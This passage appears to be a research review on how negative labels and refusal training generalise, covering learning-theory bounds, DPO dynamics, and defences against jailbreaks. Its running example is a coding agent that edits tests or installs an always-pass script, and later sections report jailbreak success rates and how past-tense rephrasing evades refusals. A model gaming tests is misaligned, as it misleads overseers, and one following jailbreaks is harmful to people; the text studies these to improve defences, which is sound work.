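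Gao and colleagues also prove that teaching with positive examples alone requires the learner to prefer the narrower rule whenever one rule in the class lies entirely inside another. Arbital's proposal for conservative concepts has much the same requirement.

These models must prevent the teacher and learner from cheating. Otherwise, the two could number the rules and the cases in advance and use the seventh case as a code for the seventh rule. Most models therefore require that once the learner has seen a teaching set, further correct labels never change its answer, which rules out such a code.

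The recursive teaching dimension of a finite class C of |C| rules is at most log₂|C|, so a class of about a million (2²⁰) rules never needs more than 20 labels. But the learner gets this benefit only if the teacher leaves out labels on purpose, and a developer who labels whatever went wrong does not do that.

### Randomly chosen labels

Developers often label a random sample of a system's behaviour because they don't know which cases would be most informative. Leslie Valiant's *PAC learning* ("probably approximately correct") is the standard model for this. It allows the learned rule to be wrong on a small share ε of cases, and allows a small probability δ that a misleading sample produces a rule with a higher error rate.

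For a finite class H that contains the right rule, the number of labels follows from a short calculation. Take a rule that is wrong on more than a share ε of cases. It fits one random label with probability less than 1 − ε. It fits m independent labels with probability less than (1 − ε)ᵐ, which is no more than e^(−εm). There are |H| rules in total, so the probability that any of the bad ones survives is at most |H| × e^(−εm). To bring this down to δ, the learner needs

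m ≥ (1/ε) × (ln|H| + ln(1/δ)).

With δ = 0.05, this gives:

| Number of rules | Errors allowed (ε) | Labels that are enough |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1% | 369 |
| 2²⁰ | 1% | 1,686 |
| 2¹⁰⁰ | 1% | 7,232 |
| 2²⁰ | 0.01% | 168,587 |

The number of labels needed grows only with the logarithm of the number of rules, so adding rules requires few extra labels. Cutting the error rate to a hundredth of its value takes a hundred times as many labels.

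These numbers are enough for any distribution of cases, but a particular distribution may need far fewer. For example, the 2²⁰ rules could be the ways of sorting the 20 poisons discussed earlier. If the 20 are equally common, 117 random labels will include all of them with at least 95% probability, while a teacher who avoids repeats needs only 20 labels.

For infinite classes, the *VC dimension* replaces ln|H|. It is the largest number of cases that the rules can sort in every possible way. For the salt limit it is 1, because no rule accepts the saltier of two burritos and rejects the other. Moran and colleagues describe the well-known result that the number of random labels a class needs depends essentially on this dimension. If a class contains every rule that accepts all but a finite set of cases, its VC dimension is infinite, because the rules can sort any finite group of cases in every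 way. So no fixed number of random labels is enough for every distribution.

Even a finite bound may not protect a developer against unwanted solutions, because the error rate ε is an average over the distribution that supplied the labels. If unwanted solutions make up less than 1% of that distribution, a rule that accepts all of them, and so has a coverage of zero, can still be 99% accurate and meet the PAC guarantee.

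Rare failures may also be missing from the data. If a failure occurs in 1 of every 10,000 cases, the chance that a random sample of 1,000 contains none is 0.9999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 90%. A developer would need about 30,000 cases for a 95% chance of seeing the failure at least once.

### When deployment differs from training

The guarantee applies to new cases from the same distribution as the training cases. Suppose a trick for faking a passing test appears in 1 in 10,000 training cases and the learned rule wrongly accepts it. This adds 0.01 percentage points to the rule's error rate. If a stronger agent discovers the trick and uses it on half of its tasks, the rule is wrong on at least half of those tasks. The agent changes the distribution by selecting high-scoring solutions that the rule accepts.

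Limiting how much more likely any case can become also limits the damage, as in Taylor's burrito example. A quantilizer that picks from the top 1% of actions can raise the error rate by at most a factor of 100. If the error rate is 1% under the original distribution, the upper bound is 100%, which guarantees nothing. To keep errors below 1% in deployment, the developer needs an original error rate of 0.01%, which takes up to 168,587 labels for the class of 2²⁰ rules.

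Ben-David, Blitzer and colleagues (2010), in *A theory of learning from different domains*, proved a more general bound:

error in deployment ≤ error in training + gap + λ

Any two rules in the class disagree at some rate in training and at some rate in deployment. The gap is the largest difference between these two rates for any pair. The last term, λ, is the lowest total error on the two distributions that any single rule in the class achieves. If the class contains the right rule, λ is zero. The bound then holds because the learned rule and the right rule are one of the pairs, so the learned rule's error can't rise by more than the gap between training and deployment. In the example of the faked test, the gap is nearly one half.

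A developer can estimate the gap without labels, because checking whether two rules disagree about a case doesn't require knowing which is right. But the estimate requires cases from deployment, and these may not include unwanted solutions that the agent finds later.

*Beyond Perturbations* (Goldwasser, Kalai and colleagues, 2020) lets the learner abstain instead. The learner receives labelled training cases and then a batch of unlabelled test cases, which an adversary may have chosen. Given enough data, for any class with a finite VC dimension, it can make few errors on the test cases and still rarely abstain on cases from the training distribution. The guarantee doesn't limit how often it abstains on other cases, so if every solution in deployment is unfamiliar, it may abstain on all of them. This is safe if a person can take over, but the labels then haven't taught the learner which new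 solutions are acceptable.

### Correcting each mistake

Developers can keep adding labels after deployment. In the most favourable model of this, cases arrive one at a time, the learner classifies each one, and someone immediately tells the learner the right answer.

The *halving algorithm* takes a majority vote among all the rules in the version space. Whenever the majority is wrong, at least half of the rules were wrong, and the learner discards them. The learner therefore makes at most log₂|H| mistakes before only the right rule remains, or at most 20 with 2²⁰ rules. The cases can come in any order, even one an opponent designed to cause as many mistakes as possible, so a change of distribution doesn't weaken the guarantee.

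The *Littlestone dimension* gives the exact number of mistakes that the best possible learner may have to make, which can be much lower than log₂|H|. For example, a learner facing the menu with at most one safe dish can reject every dish until somebody corrects it, and then it knows the answer. The four classes compare as follows, with k at least 1 and less than n:

| Rules over n cases | Labels if the learner assumes nothing about the teacher | Labels from a helpful teacher | Most mistakes with correction |
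|---|---|---|---|
| Everything up to a limit | 2 | 1 | About log₂ n |
| At most one case is acceptable | n | 1 | 1 |
| At most k cases are unacceptable | n | k | k |
| Any combination | n | n | n |

Repeated correction works well for rules that have some structure. It does little for unrelated exceptions, because the learner may have to make a separate mistake on each one. There is then no limit on the number of mistakes if the exceptions are unlimited.

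The mistake bound also doesn't limit when the mistakes happen. A system could make 19 in its first week and the twentieth ten years later. The bound counts a harmless mistake the same as a fatal one. Somebody has to notice and correct each mistake, which may no longer be possible once a system can prevent further edits, as in Arbital's heroin example.

Li and colleagues cite a similar bound for learners that produce solutions and are never corrected. The learner is given a list of N infinite sets, one of which contains exactly the acceptable solutions. In each round, it produces one solution and then sees a new acceptable example, but it isn't told whether its own solution was acceptable. A suitable learner produces at most log₂ N unacceptable solutions, which is 20 for 2²⁰ sets, as with the halving algorithm. This bound requires the list to be finite and to contain the right set. For infinite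 lists, even a VC dimension of 1 doesn't guarantee a limit on mistakes, and Li and colleagues construct such a list where the learner can be wrong in every round.

### What each position assumes

Each of the three positions is correct for some class of rules. The view that a label removes only what it shows is correct if unwanted solutions are like arbitrary exceptions. Yudkowsky's claim about the complexity of human values is, in effect, that many unwanted solutions are like this. If so, even an ideal teacher would need 100 labels for 100 such solutions, and a developer who discovered them only through failures would need 100 failures to find them all.

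The view that a capable learner can infer the rule depends on the learner having few serious alternatives or preferring the intended rule. If the 100 unwanted solutions fall into ten families and the learner already treats each family as a unit, ten labels can be enough. If a single concept of cheating covers them all, one label may be enough. But the intended rule must be among those the learner considers. Otherwise, the PAC calculation and the halving algorithm no longer guarantee a correct rule, and more labels may only lead the learner to the best of the wrong rules.

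To teach a model with examples of wanted solutions, the developer must be able to supply good ones, and the system must be able to do without many other acceptable solutions. The learner must also prefer narrow rules, because positive examples can't correct a rule that is too broad. Stating a principle instead removes rules from the set the learner considers before it sees any labels.

A large neural network can represent all these kinds of rules, including a bare list of exceptions, so the number of labels it needs in practice depends on which kind its training tends to produce.

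## What does a negative label change inside a language model?

In learning theory, a label is a constraint that a rule either meets or breaks. Training a language model on a label instead makes small changes to a huge number of weights, which changes the probabilities of many replies at once. The labelled reply may become rare while the model remains just as likely as before to give an unwanted reply.

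### Five losses

A language model writes in *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a score *z*ᵥ for each possible next token *v* and converts the scores into probabilities with the *softmax* function:

πᵥ = e^(*z*ᵥ) / (the sum of e^*z* over all tokens)

The probabilities add up to 1, so lowering one score raises the probability of every other token, even if no other score changes. Training adjusts the weights in small steps to reduce a *loss*, a number that measures how badly the model does on an example. The five forms of negative example have different losses. Here π(y) is the probability of reply y to a given prompt, y⁺ is a wanted reply and y⁻ an unwanted one:

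| Form | Loss | Effect of one step |
|---|---|---|
| A 0 label for a classifier | −log(1 − p) | Lowers p, the classifier's probability that the case is acceptable |
| Restraint shown as the right reply | −log π(y⁺) | Raises y⁺ and takes probability from other replies |
| The lower-ranked of two replies | −log σ(β[log(π(y⁺)/π₀(y⁺)) − log(π(y⁻)/π₀(y⁻))]) | Widens the gap between y⁺ and y⁻ |
| A negative reward of −1 | π(y⁻) | Lowers y⁻, and other replies gain what it loses |
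| A document | −log π(the document's text) | Raises every word of the document, including any it condemns |

The first two are forms of *cross-entropy*, the usual loss for predicting a label or a word. The classifier has only two possible answers, so any probability taken from "acceptable" goes to "unacceptable". Training the classifier changes nothing in the language model until a developer uses the classifier to filter the model's replies or set its rewards.

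A developer can also apply the penalty −log(1 − p) directly to each token of a bad reply, where p is the probability the model gives that token. According to *Negative Self-Distillation* (2026), the downward push on a token's score is then proportional to p, so it is strongest for the most probable tokens. These are probably prepositions, punctuation and set phrases, which good replies need too, so the model becomes less fluent. *RIFT* (2026) instead uses a penalty linear in p, because its gradient with respect to p stays bounded. The push on the score is then p(1 − p), which at p = 0.99 is about 0.01 instead of 0.99. This protects grammar, but it also does little to correct a mistake that has a probability close to 1.

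The third loss belongs to *direct preference optimisation* (DPO), which trains a model on pairs of replies, one preferred and one unwanted. π₀ is the model before this training, σ maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and β sets how strongly the loss responds to the gap between the two replies' log-probabilities. The loss depends only on how much that gap has grown, so both replies can become less likely while the loss falls, provided that the unwanted one's log-probability falls further.

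### Three replies

Suppose a coding agent given a faulty program has a 0.6 probability of editing the tests, a 0.3 probability of replacing the testing software with a script that always reports success, and a 0.1 probability of repairing the fault. A developer labels only editing the tests as unwanted and trains the agent until the probability of that response falls to 0.06.

If training lowers only the first score, the script and the repair share the remaining 0.94 of the probability in the same 3 to 1 ratio as before. The script rises to about 0.71 and the repair to about 0.24. The labelled reply is now 90% less likely, but the chance of an unwanted reply has fallen only from 0.9 to about 0.77.

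A negative reward also moves the other scores. Zhu, Xia and colleagues (2025), in *The Surprising Effectiveness of Negative Reinforcement in LLM Reasoning*, derive the changes when training penalises token y:

change in *z*ᵧ ∝ −πᵧ(1 − πᵧ)

change in *z*ᵥ ∝ πᵥπᵧ, for any other token *v*

Treating each reply as one token, the script's score at first rises three times as fast as the repair's, because the script is three times as likely. The repair climbs to about 0.12, then loses ground as the script pulls away. Here is where each kind of training would leave the agent if it took small steps and the replies had nothing in common inside the model:

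| Training | Edits the tests | Installs the script | Repairs the fault |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 |
| Lower the first score only | 0.06 | 0.71 | 0.24 |
| Negative reward for the edit | 0.06 | 0.86 | 0.08 |
| DPO, repair ranked above edit | 0.06 | 0.25 | 0.69 |
| Cross-entropy on the repair | 0.06 | 0.05 | 0.89 |

After the negative reward, the agent cheats 92% of the time, up from 90%. Training on the repair with cross-entropy makes both kinds of cheating rare without labels on either kind.

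### Neighbours that fall together

Replies do have things in common inside a real model, because the same weights produce all of them. Ren and Sutherland (2024), in *Learning Dynamics of LLM Finetuning*, split the effect of one training step on another reply into three factors:

change in log-probability ≈ −η × *A* × *K* × *G*

*G* is the push that the loss gives to the trained reply, η is the step size, and *A* accounts for probabilities adding up to 1. *K* measures how similar the two cases are to the model, by comparing how each one's scores depend on the weights. Training on one case barely affects the other when *K* is close to zero, and the effect grows with *K*. For instance, teaching a small network that a picture shows a handwritten 4 also makes it more likely to read a similar-looking 9 as a 4.

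This could help the developer in the example. Suppose training lowers the probability of editing the tests to 0.06 and leaves the repair's score unchanged. If the script's score falls half as far as the score for editing tests, the script's probability drops to 0.25 and the repair's rises to 0.69. If the two scores fall equally far, the repair's probability rises to 0.91. The script becomes less likely than it was before training only if its score falls at least 45% as far as the score for editing tests.

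Ren and Sutherland looked for this effect in models of up to 2.8 billion parameters. They trained the models with DPO on 5,000 pairs of replies and tracked the likelihood of replies that were not in the training data. Rephrasings of a rejected reply became less likely along with it, but more slowly, so the label affected some unseen replies. However, a rephrasing is much more similar to the original reply than one method of cheating is to another.

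A model can also judge similarity differently from a person. When Ren and Sutherland fine-tuned a model on different kinds of reply, it treated everything written by ChatGPT as very similar, whatever the text meant. If a developer's negative examples share a style as well as a fault, the label may also affect other replies in that style, even those without the fault.

The same kind of influence operates between prompts. *Discern Truth from Falsehood* (2026) uses Ren and Sutherland's formula to study over-refusal, in which a model trained to decline harmful requests also declines harmless ones that resemble them.

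### When the wanted reply falls too

When the wanted reply resembles the unwanted one, DPO can make the wanted reply less likely even as the training loss falls. The lost probability goes to replies that are not in the pair. Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) call this *likelihood displacement* in *Unintentional Unalignment*.

They first showed this in about the simplest setting possible. A model reads a statement and gives a one-word answer on whether it agrees. Razin and colleagues fine-tuned three models on the preferred answers, then trained each with DPO on a single prompt:

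| Model | Preferred over rejected | Largest fall in the preferred answer | Other answers that gained |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo-1B | "No" over "Never" | 0.85 to 0.01 | "Yes" |
| Gemma-2B | "No" over "Never" | 0.65 to 0.44 | "yes", "Yeah" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Sure" over "Yes" | 0.98 to 0.39 | "Maybe", "No", "Never" |
| Llama-3-8B | "Yes" over "No" | 0.99 to 0.03 | "yes" and other spellings |

The last case is harmless, since the probability moved to words with the same meaning. In the other three, some of it moved to words with a different or opposite meaning.

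This happens because of how a model scores words. It represents the prompt and each word as lists of numbers, and a word's score is the inner product of its list with the prompt's. DPO moves the prompt's numbers in the direction of the preferred word's numbers minus the rejected word's. In an invented example, the first number records whether a word is negative and the second how common it is. Suppose the preferred word "No" is (1, 1), the rejected word "Never" is (1, 0) and "Yes" is (−1, 1.5). Subtracting "Never" from "No" leaves (0, 1), because the negative meaning they share cancels out. A step in that direction adds 1 to the score of "No" and 1.5 to the score of "Yes", so "Yes" gains more than the word the developer wanted.

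For longer replies, Razin and colleagues measure similarity with the *CHES score* (centred hidden embedding similarity). Let H⁺ and H⁻ be the sums of the lists of numbers that the model computes as it reads the preferred and rejected replies. The score is

⟨H⁺, H⁻⟩ − ‖H⁺‖²

where the first term is an inner product and the second is the squared length of H⁺. The higher a group of pairs scored, the more its preferred replies lost probability in training. Counting how many edits would turn one reply into the other did not predict the loss.

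The effect can undo safety training. Razin and colleagues tried to strengthen refusals in two models that already refused most unsafe requests. Each model wrote two replies to every unsafe prompt, and a refusal always ranked above a reply that complied. DPO on these pairs cut the refusal rate on the training prompts from 74.4% to 33.4% for Llama-3-8B-Instruct and from 80.5% to 54.8% for Gemma-2B-IT. Rates on held-out prompts fell by similar amounts. For over 70% of prompts, both replies were refusals, so the training made one refusal less likely in favour of another. Some of the probability then went to replies that complied.

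This can happen even when every label is correct. Training on only the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall and raised the refusal rate. Most of the troublesome pairs had two refusals or two non-refusals, while pairs with one of each tended to be safer. Razin and colleagues also accept that displacement is probably harmless in much ordinary training, because DPO often improves a model's general performance.

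This complicates the advice to use near misses. Winston's arch program learned most from two drawings that differed in one respect, and Hamdan and Yuret found that during one phase of training, an extra wrong answer could improve accuracy ten times as much as an extra right one. In DPO, the model may represent two replies that differ in only one respect so similarly that lowering the probability of one also lowers the probability of the other. A repair and an attempt that edits the tests could still make a good pair even if they share many words, because the CHES score depends on the model's representations. But a developer would need to measure the score on the model in question.

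### The squeezing effect

Pushing down a reply that the model would hardly ever have given can do more damage than pushing down a common one. Suppose a model has four possible replies with probabilities 0.7, 0.2, 0.099 and 0.001, and the developer wants the second. The developer labels the fourth as wrong and takes one large step to reduce its log-probability:

| | Most likely | Wanted | Another | Labelled wrong |
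|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | 0.700 | 0.200 | 0.099 | 0.001 |
| After | 0.799 | 0.139 | 0.062 | 0.0002 |

The labelled reply's probability could fall by at most 0.001, yet the most likely reply's probability rose by about 0.1, nearly all of it from the other two replies, which had no label. The step raises the score of each reply except the labelled one in proportion to that reply's probability, so the highest score increases its lead over the rest. Ren and Sutherland call this the *squeezing effect* and prove that it occurs in a simple softmax classifier.

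This matters for DPO because developers often use pairs of replies that people or another model wrote in advance, and the model being trained may assign both replies a low probability. In Ren and Sutherland's experiments, the wanted replies, the rejected replies and the rephrasings of both all became less likely during DPO. But the average log-probability of the text built by choosing the most likely token at each step rose from −113 to −63. This text isn't necessarily a good reply, and making it ever more likely may lead the model to repeat stock phrases.

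Their remedy is to teach the model the unwanted replies first. They fine-tuned one model on both replies in each pair and another on the wanted replies only, then trained both with DPO. Before DPO, the model that had learned the unwanted replies was slightly worse. After four rounds of DPO, ChatGPT preferred its answers over the other model's 69% of the time, and Claude preferred them 60% of the time. The unwanted replies were no longer so unlikely when DPO began, so making them less likely reduced the probability of other replies less.

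*Learning Dynamics of VLM Finetuning* (2025), which studies models that handle images as well as text, also traces the effect to rejected replies that a model already distinguishes from good ones. It attributes the problem to training that pushes too hard against these replies, not to preference training itself. If this is right, the riskiest examples to label are absurd kinds of cheating that the agent would never have tried.

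### Learning from wrong answers alone

After these results, training on nothing but wrong answers looks like a bad idea. Zhu and colleagues tried it on mathematics problems, and it worked about as well as standard methods. They used 7,500 training problems, had the model write eight answers to each and checked the answers automatically. One run penalised wrong answers and ignored right ones. Another rewarded right answers and ignored wrong ones. These are the results for Qwen2.5-Math-7B on the test problems:

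| Training | Solved in one attempt | Solved at least once in 256 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 63.2% | 96.9% |
| Right answers only | 74.1% | 91.2% |
| Wrong answers only | 75.7% | 96.9% |
| Both, with right answers given a tenth of the weight | 76.6% | 96.7% |

If the model could learn from every possible reply at once, rewarding right replies and penalising wrong ones would produce the same gradient. Every reply is either right or wrong, so reducing the total probability of wrong replies is the same as increasing the total for right ones. The two runs presumably differ because each step uses only a few sampled answers. Rewarding the right answers in the sample concentrates probability on those solutions at the expense of other correct ones, whereas penalising the wrong answers shifts probability to other replies the model already found likely, which can include correct solutions it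 did not sample.

The conditions were also much more favourable than in the example with the coding agent. The checker marked every wrong answer it received, so a near variant was penalised as soon as the model tried it. If the developer in that example had a checker that caught the script as well as the edited tests, the same training would push the repair's probability towards 1. Squeezing was unlikely, because the model produces a reply with a probability of 0.001, and so can be penalised for it, only about once in a thousand attempts. The model could also already solve nearly all the problems given enough tries, so there was usually a right answer to gain the probability that the wrong ones lost.

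Training on wrong answers did not add to the problems the model could solve in 256 attempts, and Zhu and colleagues conclude that the training refined existing knowledge. *Post-Training with Policy Gradients* (2026) proves a related limit for a simplified, linear model. Rewarding final answers efficiently raises the probability of replies that were already reasonably likely under the original model. Learning other replies can require a number of rewarded attempts that grows exponentially with the reply's length. Rewarding individual steps can reduce that number.

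Success therefore depends on a checker that detects the whole class of wrong answers. The coding agent's automatic checker is its set of tests, so a trick that passes the tests without solving the problem would earn a reward.

### Warnings in the training text

Training raises the probability of each word in a document given the words before it, even when the document condemns a practice. The loss includes no penalty for the condemned practice. If the text is "DO NOT USE" followed by insecure code, the model learns to write "DO NOT USE" and then to write the insecure code.

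This would explain why Enkhbayar's model, trained on insecure code with warnings, still wrote insecure code 76.7% of the time. Its original rate was 16.7%. Training on fiction or news stories that only mentioned security flaws raised that to 23.3%, while training on secure code with no mention of flaws lowered it to 10%.

Enkhbayar looked for an explanation in the model's internal activity. One feature associated with running code had an activation of 150 to 180 for insecure code, with or without a warning, and below 20 for secure code. A simple classifier trained to recognise the activity behind unlabelled insecure code also recognised it in the versions with warnings. So the warning seems not to have changed how the model represented the code internally. Switching off several such features while the model was writing left the rate at 88%, but fine-tuning the model with them switched off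 brought it to zero.

These findings need caution. Enkhbayar's paper is a preprint, submitted with an application to a research training programme. The behavioural results come from Llama-3.2-3B, but the analysis of features meant to explain them comes from Gemma-2-2B. Each rate appears to come from 30 outputs. If so, the results don't rule out that a warning lowers the rate by as much as 27 percentage points, and the gap between 16.7% and 10% is only two outputs. The prompt tests are also hard to reconcile with the other results. In one, telling the model that security didn't matter raised the rate from 7% to 20%, although the starting rate should have been near 77%.

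A model can also leak text that it was actually penalized for writing. Roger (2023), in *Large Language Models Sometimes Generate Purely Negatively-Reinforced Text*, showed a 160-million-parameter model certain passwords only in examples where training discouraged it from writing them. In one set-up, the model later guessed those passwords 13% more often than chance. The effect is modest and the model was small, but the result gives developers a reason to keep secrets out of their negative examples.

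### Which forms give the probability a destination

Training with cross-entropy on a good reply raises that reply's probability, so the combined probability of all other replies, including ones nobody has thought of, must fall. This holds for the training prompt, and for other prompts only as far as the model treats them as similar. Training on a document likewise raises the probability of the document's own text, so it should contain only text that the developer would be content for the model to write.

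DPO trains on pairs of wanted and unwanted replies, but its loss does not require the wanted reply to become more probable. A cross-entropy term on the wanted reply adds that requirement. In Razin and colleagues' experiments, adding this term kept DPO from lowering the refusal rate, though choosing pairs with more distinct replies raised the rate further.

A negative reward tells a language model only what to avoid, so what it produces instead depends largely on what it was already likely to produce. A 0 label gives a classifier a definite answer, but if the developer uses that answer only to penalise the language model, the penalty still doesn't show the model what to produce instead. Both methods work well if the most likely alternative is a correct solution, as it often was in the mathematics problems, but the developer will need another label if that alternative is another way to cheat.

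## Does training on observed harmful requests cover new ones?

Companies that build chatbots train them to refuse harmful requests, such as requests for help making a weapon. In the simplest form of *refusal training*, a developer collects harmful requests, writes a refusal for each one and fine-tunes the model on the pairs. Nobody can collect every harmful request, so the developer needs the model to also refuse requests that weren't in the training data. Users have long tried to get past this training with *jailbreaks*, prompts designed to get a harmful answer from a model that would normally refuse. Their attempts have given researchers many chances to measure how far refusals extend beyond the labelled requests.

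Even a fairly small set of examples can reduce unsafe replies to new harmful requests, though many may remain. Zhang, Abdullah and colleagues (2026), in *When Safety Becomes An Outlier*, fine-tuned Llama-3-8B, a small open model, on 1,000 harmful requests with refusals and 9,000 ordinary requests with normal answers. They tested it on 520 harmful requests from a different collection. A safety classifier rated 44.6% of its replies unsafe, compared with 92.5% for an uncensored version of the model.

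### Where refusals stop

*Jailbroken* (2023), by Alexander Wei, Nika Haghtalab and Jacob Steinhardt, gives one explanation for such gaps. A language model learns to understand requests from an enormous range of text, but its safety training covers a much narrower range. As a result, the model can understand some kinds of input for which it has not learned to refuse harmful requests. They call this *mismatched generalization* and argue that making models larger would not solve it by itself.

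If they are right, coverage can fall even as a model learns to refuse more forms of harmful request. Suppose a model understands harmful requests in 100 forms and refuses them in 90. If a later version understands 200 forms and refuses 150, its coverage has dropped from 90% to 75%.

In *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?* (2024), Maksym Andriushchenko and Nicolas Flammarion found that models trained to refuse harmful requests often failed to refuse them when they were rephrased in the past tense. Adding past-tense requests to the fine-tuning data closed this gap. The models already understood the past tense, so they could recognise these requests as harmful, but their refusals depended more on wording than a developer would have expected.

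The repair suggests that a few labelled examples can teach a model to refuse a whole class of requests. The number of possible past-tense requests is unlimited, yet a limited set of examples covered them. But somebody had to discover that class first, and fixing one weakness doesn't show whether others remain.

Models from 2025 still had large gaps. In *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks*, Irpan, Turner and colleagues (2025) found that 67.8% of jailbreaks succeeded against Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash on ClearHarm, a collection of harmful requests. In *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation*, Han, Fujimoto and colleagues (2026) tested three smaller models, and between 32% and 38% of a fixed set of jailbreaks succeeded. When the attacker could adapt to each model, the average success rate rose to about 97%. These rates may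 not apply to companies' current products, which may be protected by newer models and separate filters.

### One example of each strategy

*Rapid Response* (Peng, Michael and colleagues, 2024) reports some of the best results from very few examples. Defences that try to stop every jailbreak in advance have a poor record, and people broke several of them within hours of release. Peng and colleagues proposed that developers instead watch for new jailbreaks and train against each one as soon as it appears. This works only if one or two examples are enough to block a whole jailbreak strategy.

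To test this, the researchers chose six known jailbreak strategies and three separate sets of 100 harmful requests. They applied the strategies to the first set to produce training examples. They applied the same strategies to the second set for an *in-distribution* test, where the cases come from the same source as the training data. For an *out-of-distribution* test, they applied altered versions of the strategies to the third set, as an attacker might after finding that the originals no longer worked.

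In the most extreme condition, the defender saw one successful jailbreak from each strategy. A language model summarised the strategy and generated about 1,000 variants aimed at other harmful goals. The researchers fine-tuned a filter on these variants and on harmless requests from ordinary users. The filter is a separate language model that reads each request before the chatbot does and decides whether to block it. They used it to protect three chatbots, including OpenAI's GPT-4o.

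On average, the filter reduced the success rate of the original strategies by 99.6% (a factor of more than 240) and that of the altered versions by 93.6% (a factor of more than 15).

Peng and colleagues gave the same jailbreaks and variants to four other defences. In one, a language model wrote text patterns that matched the jailbreaks. With one example per strategy, these patterns cut the success of the original strategies more than 15-fold, but they lost much more of their effect on altered versions than the fine-tuned filter did. A text pattern matches only particular strings of characters, whereas the filter began with a language model's general knowledge of what texts mean. The labels were identical, so the difference in coverage came from the learner, as Mitchell's account of inductive bias would predict.

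The generated variants also accounted for much of the filter's effectiveness. When the researchers trained the filter without them, repeating the observed jailbreaks to keep the amount of training the same, 12% of attacks succeeded across the two tests combined. With 1,000 variants per strategy, about 1.3% did. A developer who has seen six jailbreaks can therefore train the filter on about 6,000 examples. The model that writes the variants in effect infers what can change while the strategy stays the same, much as Armstrong wanted his robot to infer the purpose of a rule about white vases.

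A more capable model might do this better. Peng and colleagues tried models with between 8 billion and 405 billion parameters. The fine-tuned filter failed about 40% less often with the strongest model than with the weakest, although the improvement was not steady. Most of the other defences gained little from a stronger model.

Every altered version used one of the six strategies the filter had been trained on. Peng and colleagues did not test the filter on a new strategy, so their results support only the claim that a filter can learn to cover each known strategy from one example. A developer would still need at least one example of every new strategy.

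Peng and colleagues also assumed that the developer could identify a successful jailbreak afterwards by checking the chatbot's replies. If nobody notices the first success, the response never starts. Even a fast response comes after the first harmful answer, so they recommend the approach mainly for cases where a single failure does little damage. They add that attackers who know how the defence works might find ways to exploit it.

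### Giving the same reply to a disguised request

If a model refuses a plain request but answers the same request inside a jailbreak, it can already produce a suitable reply. *Consistency training* teaches it to give that reply in both cases. Irpan and colleagues made several jailbreak versions of each harmful request in a set. They kept only the cases in which the model refused the plain request and answered the jailbreak, which left 830 to 1,330, depending on the model.

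They compared two ways of using these pairs. *Output matching*, which James Chua and colleagues had developed to reduce biased reasoning, uses cross-entropy to train the model to answer the jailbreak with its own refusal of the plain request. The training data contain no harmful replies, and nobody has to write the refusals.

*Activation matching* works on the numbers that the model computes as it reads a prompt. The loss is the average of

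‖h(jailbreak) − h₀(plain)‖²

where h₀(plain) is the list of numbers that the original model computes at one position and layer for the plain request, and h(jailbreak) is the corresponding list from the model in training when it reads the jailbreak. Irpan and colleagues used only the positions where the two prompts end in the same text. The method trains the model to process that text as if the jailbreak's additions were absent.

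For Gemini 2.5 Flash, output matching reduced the jailbreak success rate from 67.8% to 2.9% on ClearHarm and from 47.2% to 8.4% on a second collection. Activation matching reduced these rates only to 52.2% and 24.0%. For Gemma 3 4B, a smaller model, output matching reduced the success rate on ClearHarm from 88.8% to 33.7%. The test prompts mixed kinds of jailbreak seen in training with new kinds, so these figures don't separately measure how well the training covered the new kinds.

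The researchers also trained with DPO, ranking the reply to the plain request above the reply to the jailbreak, so that each pair included an explicit negative example. On Gemini 2.5 Flash, DPO stopped jailbreaks about as well as output matching did, with 3.5% succeeding on ClearHarm. For that model, showing it the wrong reply as well as the right one brought no clear gain in safety over showing it the right one alone.

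Consistency training can only spread behaviour the model already has. If the model answers a harmful request in its plain form, the procedure would teach it to answer the jailbreak version too, so Irpan and colleagues removed such cases.

Han and colleagues identified a further weakness. In output matching, a model learns from replies generated once, before training begins, and may memorise the particular prompts and refusals it sees. In their *on-policy* version, the model keeps writing new replies to jailbreaks as it changes. A frozen copy of the original model reads the plain request and calculates how likely it would have been to write each token of those replies. For each token yₜ, training reduces

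δₜ = log π(yₜ | jailbreak) − log π₀(yₜ | plain request)

where both probabilities also depend on the earlier tokens of the reply. Suppose the model in training gives a token of a harmful answer a probability of 0.5, while the frozen copy gives it 0.01. Then δₜ is log 50, or about 3.9, and training makes the token less likely. If the probabilities are the other way round, δₜ is −3.9, and training makes it more likely.

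Unlike training on a fixed list of negative examples, this method also lowers the probability of a new harmful answer the model switches to, because that answer appears among its replies. The frozen copy also favours refusals, so the probability removed from harmful answers can shift to refusals. In the earlier coding agent example, the single label on editing the tests neither discouraged new unwanted solutions nor favoured an acceptable one.

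Han and colleagues trained on 100 harmful requests with jailbreak versions and tested on 100 others in the same format. Both methods, output matching and the on-policy version, almost eliminated successful attacks on all three models. They then trained a separate attacking model against each defended model. Its attacks succeeded on about 12% of the held-out requests for Qwen3-4B and 4% for Qwen3-8B when the defence was output matching, compared with 0% and 1% when it was the on-policy version. The two methods were about equally safe on the third model, gpt-oss-20b.

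The paper gives conflicting averages for output matching in this test. According to the abstract, the method stopped 87% of attacks, so 13% succeeded. The results section instead gives an attack success rate of 5%, which fits the figures for individual models better. The attacking model had a fixed number of training rounds, and with more rounds it might have done better against either method.

Output matching reduced gpt-oss-20b's accuracy to below 10% on all three tests of general ability, whereas the on-policy version kept much more of its accuracy. A model that can no longer answer questions may seem safe only because it can't answer harmful requests either.

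In a separate experiment, Han and colleagues tested whether training on some areas of safety improved warnings in others. They used 104 safety facts, such as that children under two should not eat whole cherry tomatoes. The frozen copy received the relevant fact along with a user's question, and the model in training received only the question. On two of three models, on-policy training produced better warnings in the new areas than ordinary fine-tuning did, and on the third it did about as well. The models presumably knew most of these facts already, so training on some of them seems to have taught the models to mention hazards more generally.

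### Which examples to label and how to word the refusal

Many of the jailbreaks a developer knows about may teach a model the same thing. In *Characterizing Model-Native Skills*, Kang, Dabas and colleagues (2026) collected 1,494 jailbreak prompts from 32 papers and looked at how Mistral-7B represented each one. Prompts from different families often had similar representations, even when their wording was very different. Labelling one prompt from each family might therefore add less variety than a person would expect.

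Kang and colleagues selected examples by how far apart they were inside the model. They reduced each prompt's representation to 25 numbers and repeatedly picked the prompt farthest from all those already chosen:

next prompt = the i with the largest value of min ‖zᵢ − zⱼ‖

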